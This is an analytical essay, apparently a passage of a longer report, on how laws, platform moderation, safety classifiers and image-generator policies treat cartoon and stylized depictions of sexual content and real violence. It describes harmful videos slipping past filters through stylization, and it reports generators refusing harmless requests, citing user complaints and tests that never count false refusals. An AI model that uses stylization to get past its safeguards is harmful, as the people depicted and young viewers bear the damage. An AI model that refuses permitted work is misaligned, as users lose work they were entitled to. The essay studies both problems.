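Several of the main laws against sexual deepfakes protect people only from images that look real. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries". But a computer-generated image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable" from an authentic one. An obvious cartoon does not meet that test, even if it is very explicit and the victim is easy to recognize.

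The test might also exclude some lifelike images. A defendant could argue that a large "AI-generated" label makes an image distinguishable from an authentic one when a person views it as a whole. If courts accepted this, a label could determine whether the law applies, even though, according to Kugler and Pace, the public thinks labels make little difference in these cases. The law also requires nudity or sexual activity, so it probably wouldn't cover most of Grok's bikini pictures, whatever their style.

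England and Wales make a similar distinction. Keren-Paz notes that the government planned to ban the creation of a sexual deepfake "which appears to be a photograph or a film", which excludes drawings. Parliament passed the ban in June 2025, and after the Grok episode the government said it would bring the ban into force early. A person there can be imprisoned for possessing an obscene cartoon of a child, but drawing one of a real adult would not violate this ban.

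The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize some sexual deepfakes by June 2027. It covers images that make it "appear as though" a person is taking part in sexually explicit activities, if someone makes them public without consent and they are likely to cause serious harm. The directive's preamble describes deepfakes as images that would falsely appear authentic, so the directive probably doesn't require states to criminalize cartoons, though national laws may go further.

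Australia's 2024 federal offense is worded more broadly. It applies to sending sexual material that "depicts, or appears to depict" an adult without consent, whether or not the material was created using technology. The wording does not require the image to look like a photograph. However, a note in the law gives realistic deepfakes as its example, so a court might read the offense more narrowly.

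Civil law, which lets victims sue, may offer more. Keren-Paz argues that English privacy law already protects private information even if it is false, and that courts should extend this protection to images known to be fake. Defamation is less promising because it depends on what readers believe. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors sued over pictures that showed their faces on other people's naked bodies. They lost because the accompanying article made clear that the pictures were fake. Defamation law therefore fits the view that the wrong lies in deception, while privacy law can fit the view that it lies in the lack of consent.

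| Law | How lifelike must the image be? | Would it reach a recognizable cartoon? |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | No |
| Ban on creating sexual deepfakes in England and Wales | Must appear to be a photograph or film | No |
| EU directive on violence against women | Must make it appear that the person is taking part in sexual activity | Probably not, though national law may |
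| Australian federal offense | No explicit requirement | Possibly |
| English privacy law | No explicit requirement | Arguably, if courts accept Keren-Paz's argument |

A person shown in a sexual cartoon may also be able to use more general laws. A man who repeatedly sends a woman sexual cartoons of herself may be guilty of harassment, and an employer who lets staff pass them around may be liable under employment law. But these laws usually depend on a pattern of behavior or on where it happens, so they may not cover a single cartoon that a stranger posts online.

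Lawmakers have reasons to punish only realistic images. A lifelike fake can do both kinds of wrong, so it is the clearest case for punishment, and artists can understand the rule. But abusers can use the rule to avoid prosecution. Someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner can ask for a detailed cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. If the wrong lies mainly in the lack of consent, they can still do much of the damage legally.

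The public may favor broader protection. In a Boston University survey described by GovTech, 84% of respondents agreed that people should be protected against unauthorized use of their voice and likeness. That principle would cover a cartoon, but many respondents might change their minds if they realized that it would also cover political cartoons.

### Sexual satire and harassment

Cartoonists have long drawn rulers naked or in bed without their permission. A law against every sexual drawing made without consent would make many of those cartoons illegal, and powerful people would be the first to use it. This is a serious problem for the view that consent is all that matters.

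The best-known American case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine labeled it a parody in small print. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that no reasonable person would take the ad as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

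The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress such a publication causes without proving that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that letting jurors punish "outrageous" speech would let them punish opinions they disliked. He also pointed to the long tradition of cruel political cartoons.

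The decision relies on the deception account. *Hustler* won because nobody would believe the advertisement. Applied to all sexual images, the same reasoning would protect obvious cartoons but not convincing deepfakes, roughly as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. But the case concerned a public figure and a written joke beside an ordinary portrait, so the Court did not have to decide whether someone may publish an explicit drawing of a preacher having sex, let alone one of a private person.

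Keren-Paz tries to separate fair satire from abuse by asking whether the sexual content comments on something the person has said or done. The main example is a 2015 poster for a rock concert in Israel. It showed Ayelet Shaked, then a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed, with an armband resembling a swastika and a headline calling her a "space whore". Keren-Paz considers the armband vile but fair, because it attacked Shaked's politics, but objects to the nudity, which had nothing to do with her politics and used her sex to demean her. By contrast, Keren-Paz thinks a naked caricature of Donald Trump would be fair comment on what Keren-Paz regards as Trump's predatory sexual behavior.

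This test identifies something important, but courts would find it hard to apply. Satirists often use nudity to suggest that a leader is weak, vain or dishonest, as in the story of the emperor with no clothes. A judge who required a link to the leader's sex life would rule out much of this work. But if any link were enough, the test would rule out almost nothing, since the people who made Shaked's poster could say they were mocking her conservatism. Judges may also find a link more easily when they share the satirist's politics, which would again raise Rehnquist's worry about punishing opinions.

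Satire can also hurt its target more than plain criticism. Keren-Paz cites a study in which people thought worse of someone after watching satire than after direct criticism, and used more dehumanizing language in comments on satirical videos. This counts against the idea that a joke is harmless because nobody takes it literally. However, political satire is partly meant to lower the public's opinion of politicians, so evidence that it does this is not enough to justify banning it.

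The harm from allowing sexual satire falls unevenly. Women in politics and journalism are frequent targets of sexual fakes, and Keren-Paz argues that sexual stigma damages their careers more than men's. Some women may leave public life or avoid entering it. The damage is not inevitable, since Shaked became a minister a few months after the poster appeared, but her case is little evidence about women who quit or never stood for office.

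It may be easier to judge how explicit a drawing is and where it appears than whether its joke is relevant. A newspaper cartoon of a naked prime minister usually shows only what it needs to make its point, and is meant for the public. An explicit drawing of her being raped, sent to her home or posted under her family photographs, is better described as a threat, even though both drawings use her likeness without consent and both may be obvious cartoons.

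Private people have a much stronger claim to protection. Suppose a man posts a sexual cartoon of a neighbor in their building's group chat. She holds no public power for the cartoon to criticize, she has no public platform for a reply, and the people who see it are her neighbors. Public opinion only partly reflects this difference. PsyPost (2022) describes research in which men considered sexual deepfakes of celebrities less harmful and less criminal than those of other people, while women made no such distinction.

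Style provides some evidence of whether a drawing is meant as commentary or as a substitute for a photograph. A cartoonist who exaggerates a politician's nose or gives them a tiny crown is plainly commenting on them. Someone who asks an image generator for a flattering, accurate cartoon of a colleague naked is more likely to want a substitute for a photograph. But an abuser can exaggerate too, such as by making a woman's body grotesque, and that may humiliate her more than a flattering picture would.

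## Does stylization mainly make harmful images harder to detect?

In December 2024, people began posting videos of real deaths in which AI had replaced the victims with Minions, the yellow characters from the animated films. Some of the videos got hundreds of thousands of views, even though the platforms prohibit such footage. Cases like this suggest that stylization may mainly help harmful images get past filters. But lifelike AI videos get past filters too, so the answer depends on whether cartoons do so more often and cause enough additional harm to outweigh any benefit to viewers.

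### "Minion gore"

404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder to Instagram* reported that people were using a commercial video generator to make footage of real murders look like scenes from a Minions film. The trend may have started in Russia, according to Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet trends. On December 14, a TikTok user posted a recording of a man's suicide with Minions added, and it got more than 250,000 views in three days. Two days later, another user posted a video of an elevator crushing someone, with a Minion in place of every person. It got more than 390,000 views in a day.

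The platforms removed many of these videos, but often only after thousands of people had seen them. 404 Media found others on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X that the companies had not detected until its reporters asked about them.

This conversion changed more than the style. An ordinary cartoon version of a photograph usually keeps the person recognizable, but a Minion has none of the victim's features and probably hides some of the injuries. A stranger might therefore be less upset, and would find it harder to identify the victim. But the video still showed how a real person died.

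A caption can also undo the anonymity. The person who posted the suicide video included the dead man's name, slightly misspelled, so anyone who knew him could tell whose death it was. People who had seen the original recording might recognize the scene even without a caption.

The cartoon could be worse than the original for the victim's family, because it turns the death into a joke. The New Zealand Classification Office's *Gore Content* explains that gore can dehumanize victims and make their suffering seem trivial, and that an edited version or a meme can still be illegal. According to its *Torture, Extreme Violence, and Extreme Cruelty Content*, the office has banned footage of real violence that people had edited to make it entertaining. Flora's *Chief Censor*, a 2026 statement by the country's chief censor, explains that it makes no difference to the law whether someone used a pen,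 a camera, a computer or AI.

However, people also mock the dead with realistic AI videos. *'Digital desecrations'* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes more than 20 AI videos that impersonated Renée Good a week after an immigration officer killed her in Minneapolis. In one, a lifelike Good jokes about her own death. Mantzarlis's publication, Indicator, flagged 102 videos to TikTok, including some that mocked other people's deaths. TikTok deleted 41 and labeled some of the others as AI-generated. The company knew about all 102, so it left the remaining videos up because of its policy or judgment, not because it failed to detect them.

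### Violence that looks like children's entertainment

WIRED reported in 2025 that AI-generated cartoon gore had appeared on YouTube channels that resembled children's programming. The Australian regulator eSafety (2026) also warns that some AI-generated children's videos contain disturbing themes disguised as child-friendly material.

*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes a more recent trend of TikTok videos in which brightly colored fruit and vegetable characters torture and dismember one another. Some copy real violence. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw, in the style of a drug cartel killing. Another opens like an official Islamic State video, and the person who posted it used hashtags that the group's supporters use to spread propaganda.

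Nobody in these videos is real, so the concern is about viewers and third parties. Pugnana worries that the videos make cruelty seem funny, and that the comments, where users explain the references, could lead young people to extremist groups. That is plausible, but the article does not show this happening to anyone. Pugnana also suggests that the videos avoid moderation "perhaps because the videos appear innocuous". This is a guess, since the article describes examples and does not measure how many such videos TikTok catches.

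Violent AI videos with human characters have escaped moderation too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) found racist AI videos, some showing attacks on migrants, that had almost 8.5 million views in total. TikTok removed 23 videos after the reporters contacted it. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes a channel that YouTube removed only after a similar inquiry.

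These reports can't show whether platforms miss cartoons more often than lifelike videos, because journalists can only find what the platforms have missed. Answering that requires testing filters on a known set of images.

### Three ways to miss a harmful cartoon

In hash matching, a program turns each image into a short string of bits, called a hash, in such a way that similar images get similar strings. It then compares the hash of each new upload, $h(x)$, with the hash of each banned image, $h(y)$, and reports a match if

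$$d\big(h(x),h(y)\big)\le t$$

Here $d$ is the number of bits that differ and $t$ is the largest difference the platform allows. If $t$ is too high, the program will match unrelated pictures.

Hash matching therefore can't find a newly generated image, whether cartoon or photorealistic. Stylization hinders hash matching when it alters a known image so much that it no longer matches, which may have happened with the Minion videos. Once a moderator identifies a converted video, the platform can add its hash to the list and find other copies of that version.

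Image classifiers can recognize new images, but they learn from examples. A classifier whose training examples of violence and nudity are mainly photographs may rely on features that drawings lack. This problem is easier to fix, because developers can add drawings to the training images.

People can also misjudge stylized images. A moderator may find a cartoon less distressing to review, but still has to recognize that it shows a real killing. A parent may assume that a video with cartoon animals is meant for children. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* that people disguise adult content as children's cartoons, and that filters which check only keywords, titles and tags often miss it. This disguise can let more videos through and also make each one more harmful, because it puts them in front of children.

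Cartoons are only one way to disguise harmful content. eSafety warns that an innocent caption or thumbnail can also make real gore look harmless at first. But most problems with AI-generated children's videos may not involve deliberate deception. Mi and colleagues asked experts in child education to check 605 AI-generated videos with child-related tags for 26 kinds of risk. Distorted bodies, a typical mistake of video generators, were among the most common problems.

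Many viewers of the Minion videos understood what they were seeing. On December 16, one TikTok user posted a video calling them terrifying and asking people to get TikTok to remove them. That video got more than 540,000 views in a day, more than the elevator video had. A cartoon style does not always stop people from complaining, though preschoolers are unlikely to report what they see.

### How well do classifiers recognize stylized images?

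Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images that people had labeled safe or unsafe. Roughly half were from the web, and the rest were from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They scored each classifier with

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and precision, $P$, is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the scores for sexual and violent images, where the classifier covers them:

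| Classifier | Training | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI | Violent, real | Violent, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real images | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| SD_Filter | Unknown | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | AI images | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
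| InstructBLIP | General-purpose | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

All three classifiers trained only on real images did worse on AI-generated images than on real ones, while the classifier trained on AI-generated images did better on them. This suggests that the training data matter more than any inherent difficulty with AI images. But many AI-generated images are photorealistic, so the table does not isolate the effect of style. Qu and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that classifiers often missed nudity and fighting depicted in an artistic style.

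They then ran a small test of style itself. They chose real sexual and violent images that the three classifiers trained on real images had identified correctly, and used AI to make increasingly painterly versions. After checking that the content had not changed, they kept 17 originals and their painterly versions. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger.

The test probably exaggerates the effect of style. The researchers chose originals that the classifiers had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Accuracy also fell when they changed the layout of the images without making them more painterly, so the classifiers may have been less accurate on unfamiliar images in general.

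Some evidence suggests that stylization doesn't always make harmful images harder to detect. The 2024 study *Advancing Content Moderation* found that two specialized moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and one from OpenAI, detected nudity better in cartoons than in photographs. The cartoons and photographs came from different collections, so the cartoons may simply have been easier to classify. Still, the result shows that some classifiers can detect nudity in stylized images.

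### Hateful images with animals in place of people

More recent models also have trouble when cartoon characters replace people. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, studied hateful pictures in which animals or a toy character stand in for an ethnic or religious group. They first tested detectors on 30 hateful images of people. They then tested five of the detectors on 4,370 AI-generated images with nonhuman characters, including edited versions of the original 30. The table shows the share of hateful images that each detector caught:

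| Detector | 30 images of people | Edited versions of those images | All 4,370 nonhuman images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

Chu and colleagues warn against comparing results from different sets of images, and a sample of 30 is very small. The people who labeled the nonhuman images had also seen the human versions, so they knew which stereotypes to look for. An ordinary viewer might miss some of those stereotypes, as the detectors did. Swapping a person for a cat also changes the subject as well as the style.

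Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the characters themselves cause many of the misses. One AI model described each image in words, and another judged whether the description was hateful. Together they caught 69.2% of the hateful images in a test set. Adding a step that rewrote the characters as people raised this to 92.7%. A smaller model trained for the task caught 97.2%, and did almost as well on the toy character, which had not been in its training images.

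This gap in detection therefore seems fixable, at least for the stereotypes in the study. The method that rewrote characters as people wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless images, but the harmless images mostly showed everyday scenes. A harder test would include works such as Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic about the Holocaust that draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats.

The study also found that image generators produced hateful pictures for 88.3% of requests. The researchers did not make matching requests for pictures of people, so this result does not show that using animals gets around the generators' safeguards.

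Filters are also unreliable in general. Two commercial moderation services detected none of the 30 hateful images of people. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted AI-generated images they considered harmful, and the moderation model ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe, though some may have involved harms it was not designed to detect. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers with human judgments of 400 generated images and found agreement of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%. Neither study separated the results by style, but together they suggest that a platform's choice of classifier can matter as much as whether an image is a cartoon.

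### Harmless art that classifiers block

Making classifiers stricter about stylized images could lead them to block more art. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media companies had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images. The table shows how many of each they flagged as unsafe:

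| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector blocked the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It seems to block less nudity in general rather than recognize art better.

The results suggest that classifiers flag nudes less often when they look less like photographs. About two thirds of the censored contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and all three classifiers flagged them more often than the WikiArt nudes. They unanimously flagged 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, who painted fairly naturalistic nudes, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, known for elongated and simplified figures. Other differences between the artists, such as the poses they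 chose, could also explain this gap.

If classifiers do treat stylized nudes more leniently, the purpose of the classifier determines whether that is a mistake. Riccio and colleagues assumed that all the artistic nudes were safe, so they counted every flagged artwork as an error. Qu and colleagues judged images by their content and intention regardless of style and counted some artistic nudes as unsafe, though they acknowledge that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it is artistic. A classifier that doesn't flag a painted nude could therefore be correct by the first study's standard and wrong by the second's.

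After retraining on art, all three classifiers improved to above 95% accuracy on WikiArt nudes and pornography, but they still wrongly flagged about 40% of the censored contemporary works. Private Detector became much stricter with those works. A model that compared images with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" correctly accepted 84.7% of the censored works, but it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, less than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2.

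### How much less harmful would a cartoon have to be?

Suppose people try to post 1,000 harmful images. As an invented example, suppose that filters catch 90% of them if they are photorealistic but only 60% if they are stylized. The number of missed images then rises from 100 to 400. The total harm is

$$H=N(1-r)h$$

where $N$ is the number of images people try to post, $r$ is the share that filters catch and $h$ is the average harm from each image that gets through. Switching from photorealistic to stylized images reduces total harm only if $400h_s<100h_p$, where $h_s$ is the harm from a stylized image and $h_p$ is the harm from a photorealistic one. Each stylized image must therefore do less than a quarter as much harm.

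This assumes that every stylized image replaces a photorealistic one that somebody would otherwise have tried to post. If the stylized images are all additional, the 100 photorealistic images still get through and another 400 join them, so total harm rises unless the stylized images are completely harmless. If only some of them are replacements, the requirement is somewhere in between:

| Share of the 1,000 stylized images that replace photorealistic ones | Harm from each stylized image must be below |
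|---|---|
| All | 1/4 of the harm from a photorealistic image |
| Half | 1/8 |
| One tenth | 1/40 |
| None | Zero |

The requirement also depends on how well the filters catch photorealistic images. If they catch 99% of photorealistic images and 90% of stylized ones, a stylized image is ten times as likely to get through. If they catch 50% and 20%, it is only 1.6 times as likely. The proportional increase can therefore be largest for the filters that work best on photorealistic images.

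Nobody has measured $h_s/h_p$ directly, and it will differ between kinds of harm. In Yang and colleagues' surgery experiment, the average rating for illustrations was about two thirds as far below neutral as that for photographs. If that distance is a fair measure of distress, the ratio was well above the quarter required in the example. For a recognizable victim of a sexual cartoon, or a family whose relative's death has become a joke, the ratio could be close to 1 or higher.

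Counting images also doesn't measure how many people see them. A filter that catches a video within a minute prevents much more harm than one that catches it after 250,000 views, but both count as successful detections. A better estimate would use the number of views before removal instead of the number of missed images, and give more weight to views by children.

The Minion videos probably replaced few originals that would otherwise have stayed up on TikTok. According to 404 Media, people could previously find such footage only in the darkest corners of the internet. The Minion versions therefore showed a real death to people who would probably never have seen it otherwise.

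## How should rules for image generators treat style?

Better filters would have caught more of the Minion videos, but filters only enforce rules, and companies must first decide whether a cartoon of a killing breaks a rule against showing killings. They can exempt stylized images, consider style as one factor among several, or prohibit certain kinds of image in any style. Developers and platforms often combine these approaches, and developers rarely mention style in their policies.

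### What developers and platforms prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibit "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", the sexualization of anyone under 18, and CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". These clauses make no exception for drawings. Only one clause refers to how a picture looks, and it prohibits using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious caricature would not break that clause, because nobody would take it for a photograph, but it could still break the ban on harassment.

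OpenAI has moved from a rule about style to a rule about consent in its video generator, Sora 2. At launch in September 2025, it restricted uploads of images "that feature a photorealistic person", according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*. That wording did not cover drawings of real people. By March 2026, users could upload pictures of people, but only after declaring that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Users can lie about consent, but the newer rule doesn't depend on how the upload looks. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated on July 22, 2025, goes further and prohibits editing pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent". Taken literally, that would stop a parent from turning a photograph of a school play into a cartoon without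 the explicit consent of everyone in it.

OpenAI's position on gore and adult sexual content is less clear. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors, and treated erotica and gore as "sensitive" but acceptable in appropriate contexts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised users the freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganized the document on October 29, 2026 around five values, including harm minimization. None of them concerns style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the red lines unchanged between the two most recent versions. The usage policies don't ban gore or consensual adult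 erotica in general, yet OpenAI tests its image generators with sexual and violent prompts that it considers violations. Someone who wants a painted nude can't tell from the usage policies alone whether ChatGPT should make it.

SpaceXSI, as Grok's developer xAI is now called, distinguishes real people from invented ones. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, prohibits "nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's "image or likeness" to show them in a sexual context. A recognizable cartoon of a real person is a likeness, so the policy seems to cover it. The policy also prohibits sexualizing children, but it has no clear rule on sexual images of invented adults. Its ban on showing "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" appears in a list of privacy violations, so it probably refers to real people.

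The company drew the same line in January 2026, when it promised to prevent "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" by Grok's account on X, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Users could still make similar pictures of imaginary characters, according to The Tatva's *X bans Grok from bikini edits on real people*, and Elon Musk defended this as the American standard for adult content. DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that the company also blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but only where such pictures were illegal. A company rule that follows local law has the same gaps as the law, and several laws against sexual deepfakes do not cover cartoons.

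Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines* are the strictest. They allow only "Safe For Work" images and prohibit gore and adult content, with no exception for style. Their definition of gore includes blood, severed limbs and pictures of shooting or bombing someone. Midjourney also prohibits anything that sexualizes minors, in "real images as well as generated images", and warns that it will be especially strict with anyone who tries to make sexualized pictures of real people.

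YouTube, which Google owns, gives style a more explicit role. Under its *Violent or graphic content policies*, also undated, YouTube is more likely to age-restrict staged violence with "real human actors" than violence in animations or video games. It generally does not remove violence that is obviously fictional, "such as with animated content". But its moderators also consider whether gore is the focus of a video, how long it lasts, whether the uploader has blurred it, and whether the title shows an intent to shock. YouTube may remove a video of a violent sexual assault, or footage that a killer filmed during a deadly attack, even if the video has an artistic purpose.

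### The case for each design

Exempting stylized images would be predictable, because an artist can usually tell whether a picture looks like a photograph, but not whether a moderator will find it too shocking. The exemption would also protect valuable work. Francisco Goya's prints *The Disasters of War* include mutilated corpses hanging from a tree, and Midjourney's rules prohibit making a similar picture. Medical illustrators have to show blood and open bodies, and patients may find their drawings easier to look at than photographs.

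However, these examples support an exception based on a picture's purpose more than one based on its style. A rule that exempts stylized pictures would block the realistic image of a wound that a trainee surgeon may need, but allow a cartoon of a mutilated body drawn only to taunt the dead person's family. Such a rule is also easier to exploit with a generator than when drawing by hand, since anyone can add "as a cartoon" to a request.

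Treating style as one factor fits the evidence on distress better, because stylization reduces distress without removing it. It also lets a developer consider the audience, the amount of gore and the reason for the request. The disadvantage is that decisions are less consistent. Three Australian classifiers disagreed about how much stylization should count in *Mortal Kombat* even though they could examine the whole game, whereas an image generator has to decide in seconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. If one request in a thousand were difficult and the system got 2% of those wrong, it would make more than 60,000 wrong decisions a week, refusing some harmless pictures and producing some harmful ones.

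A rule that ignores style makes most sense when the harm does not depend on whether viewers believe the image is real. It also gives users no reason to switch to a cartoon to get around it. How much defensible work the rule blocks depends on what the developer bans. A ban limited to sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent would block little that anybody could defend, apart from some sexual satire of politicians. Midjourney's much longer list of banned content would block a lot of serious art.

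Midjourney justifies its rules by saying that its community is open by default and should welcome as many people as possible. That is a good reason to keep gore out of a shared gallery, where people come across pictures they did not ask for. But the same rules cover images that users make on private servers and never show to anyone. Developers may also want to protect their reputations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 27, 2025 included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A company may reasonably choose not to sell pornography or gore, but that choice is not evidence that a drawing would hurt anyone.

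Refusing harmless requests has a downside that developers' tests can easily miss. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, with prompts it wrote to produce prohibited pictures. The main model's safeguards let such a picture through for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.64% of the violent ones, compared with 2.07% and 1.93% for the previous version, but the differences were not statistically significant. The samples were probably small, since the sexual percentages would fit one picture in 193 getting through for the new version and four in 193 for the older one.

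The results include no figure for harmless requests that the system refused, so a generator that rejected every painting of a battle could still score very well on this test. OpenAI also does not separate the results by style, so the results do not show whether cartoons get past the generator's own checks more often than photorealistic pictures.

Some users already think ChatGPT is too restrictive. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user complained that ChatGPT still ruled out explicit content after the company's chief executive had promised erotica for adults, and asked what the company counted as erotica. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that other users had spent months asking for looser rules. Such complaints are evidence that people notice the refusals, but not of how often the refusals are mistaken.

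Making a picture that stays within the rules is sometimes better than refusing. In the same test, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, but 83.1% of the violent ones led to a picture that broke no rule. OpenAI does not explain the difference. A possible reason is that a generator can satisfy much of a request for a battle while leaving out the worst injuries, which is harder when the explicit content is the whole point of the request.

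### Six requests

The table shows how a pure version of each design would treat six requests, leaving aside legal requirements. For the last design, the assumed list is short: sexual images of children, sexual images of real people without their consent, and real killings turned into entertainment.

| Request | Style is an exemption | Style is one factor | Style is irrelevant for listed categories | Who is most at risk |
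|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painted battle with gore | Make it | Make it for adults | Not on the list, so make it | Viewers |
| A cartoon fight for young children | Make it | Make it if it is mild and hard to copy | Not on the list, so make it | Viewers and the children they might hit |
| An explicit drawing of an invented adult | Make it | Probably make it for adults | Not on the list, so make it | Viewers and their partners |
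| A sexual cartoon of a named classmate | Make it | Uncertain | Refuse | The classmate |
| An anime-style sexual image of a child | Make it | Uncertain | Refuse | Any real child it is based on; possibly other children |
| A cartoon conversion of a real killing | Make it | Depends on the purpose | Refuse if it is entertainment | The victim's family |

The battle is the easiest case for leniency, because the person who asked for it expects to see blood and nobody recognizable is in it. Rendering it as a painting will probably make it less upsetting for anyone else who sees it, although an expressionist style could make the soldiers' pain more vivid. A photorealistic version with invented soldiers might be acceptable to the same adult, but somebody could pass it off as footage of a real massacre. A painted style protects third parties from that deception, and a visible label might offer some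 of the same protection.

All three designs would let the generator make the children's cartoon, but an exemption would also let it make a cartoon in which a smiling character holds a friend's head under water. A developer should therefore consider whether the act is easy to imitate and whether the victim seems unhurt, and give little weight to the cartoon style. OpenAI prohibits exposing minors to "graphic" violent content, but a drowning shown as painless might not count as graphic.

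Companies disagree about explicit drawings. Midjourney would refuse to generate one, while X still allowed sexualized pictures of imaginary characters in January 2026. The evidence does not show that a drawing of consensual sex affects viewers less than a photorealistic picture of the same scene. A developer that wants to permit only the drawing therefore needs another reason, such as the risk that people will mistake a lifelike picture for one of a real person. Sexual violence needs separate rules, because a drawing can make an assault look exciting, just as a photograph can.

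Exempting stylized images is clearly wrong in the classmate's case, because people can recognize her from her name alone. Treating style as one factor is only slightly better, because the cartoon style would still count in favor of a picture meant to degrade someone. If she is under 18, the picture is also a sexual image of a child.

This rule is hard to enforce because a generator will not recognize most private people. It has to rely on clues, such as a full name, a mention of a school or an uploaded photograph. OpenAI checks uploaded pictures together with the written request to detect malicious edits, which should catch some cases where neither the picture nor the request looks suspicious alone.

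The anime image is different if the child is invented, because nobody has shown that such drawings either cause or prevent abuse. That uncertainty is a serious objection to imprisoning people for owning them, but a weaker objection to a developer's refusal to generate them, which leaves people free to draw. A developer also can't be sure that the child is invented, since a user may be describing a child they know. The fictional setting may also be a cover. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes users who upload CSAM as part of a fictional sexual role play. Refusing in every style is therefore reasonable even without proof that the drawings lead to abuse.

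OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Midjourney all prohibit sexualizing children, but their policies do not mention drawings or cartoons. The term "AI generated" leaves it unclear whether the bans cover them, because it describes how someone made a picture and not what it looks like. Adding the words "in any style" would make it clear that the bans include drawings and cartoons.

The cartoon of a real killing shows how an exemption for fiction can let real violence through. YouTube's leniency towards animation applies to "dramatized or fictional" violence, so it doesn't cover a converted recording. But a moderator who sees yellow cartoon characters may assume the video is fiction and apply the lenient rule anyway. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had a similar weakness because it allowed models to transform user-supplied gore, which could include turning a recording of a death into a cartoon.

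A ban on all such conversions would go too far. Journalists may animate a killing to explain how the police account differs from the recording, and a drawing can spare the family from seeing the victim's face again. These images have the same style as the Minion videos but differ in their purpose and their treatment of the victim. A developer could refuse conversions that make a real death funny or gory and allow explanatory ones that leave out the victim's face and name.

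### How old is a drawn character?

Rules against sexual images of children require somebody to judge age, and a drawn character has no real age to check. Many anime artists give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, which can make them look young. Users can also state an age that doesn't match the picture, for example by describing a character with a child's body as a 900-year-old vampire.

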